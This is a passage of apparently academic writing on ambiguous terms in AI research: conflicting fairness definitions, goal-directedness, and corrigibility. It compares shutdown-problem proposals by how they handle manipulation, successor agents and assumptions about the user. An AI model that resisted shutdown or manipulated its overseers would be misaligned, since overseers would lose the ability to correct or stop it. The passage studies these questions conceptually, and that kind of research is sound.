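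The other explanation is that each word covers more than one thing. This is close to proved for fairness, since the definitions have had a common framework for a decade and researchers have used it to show that they conflict. It is also plausible for goal-directedness, because a goal may predict what a system does now even if the system would not adapt to a change. Forecasting the system's behavior in familiar conditions may require knowing only whether the goal predicts it, but forecasting what the system will do after an intervention requires knowing whether it would adapt.

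Corrigibility can mean the capacity to learn from correction or the willingness to shut down. These are different properties, so no proof will make them equivalent. Proposals for the shutdown problem differ less. They all require an agent to obey a request to stop, and vary mainly in how they treat manipulation and successors and how much they assume about the user. Researchers might still find a shared core among these proposals if they can define manipulation without relying on the user's vigilance.
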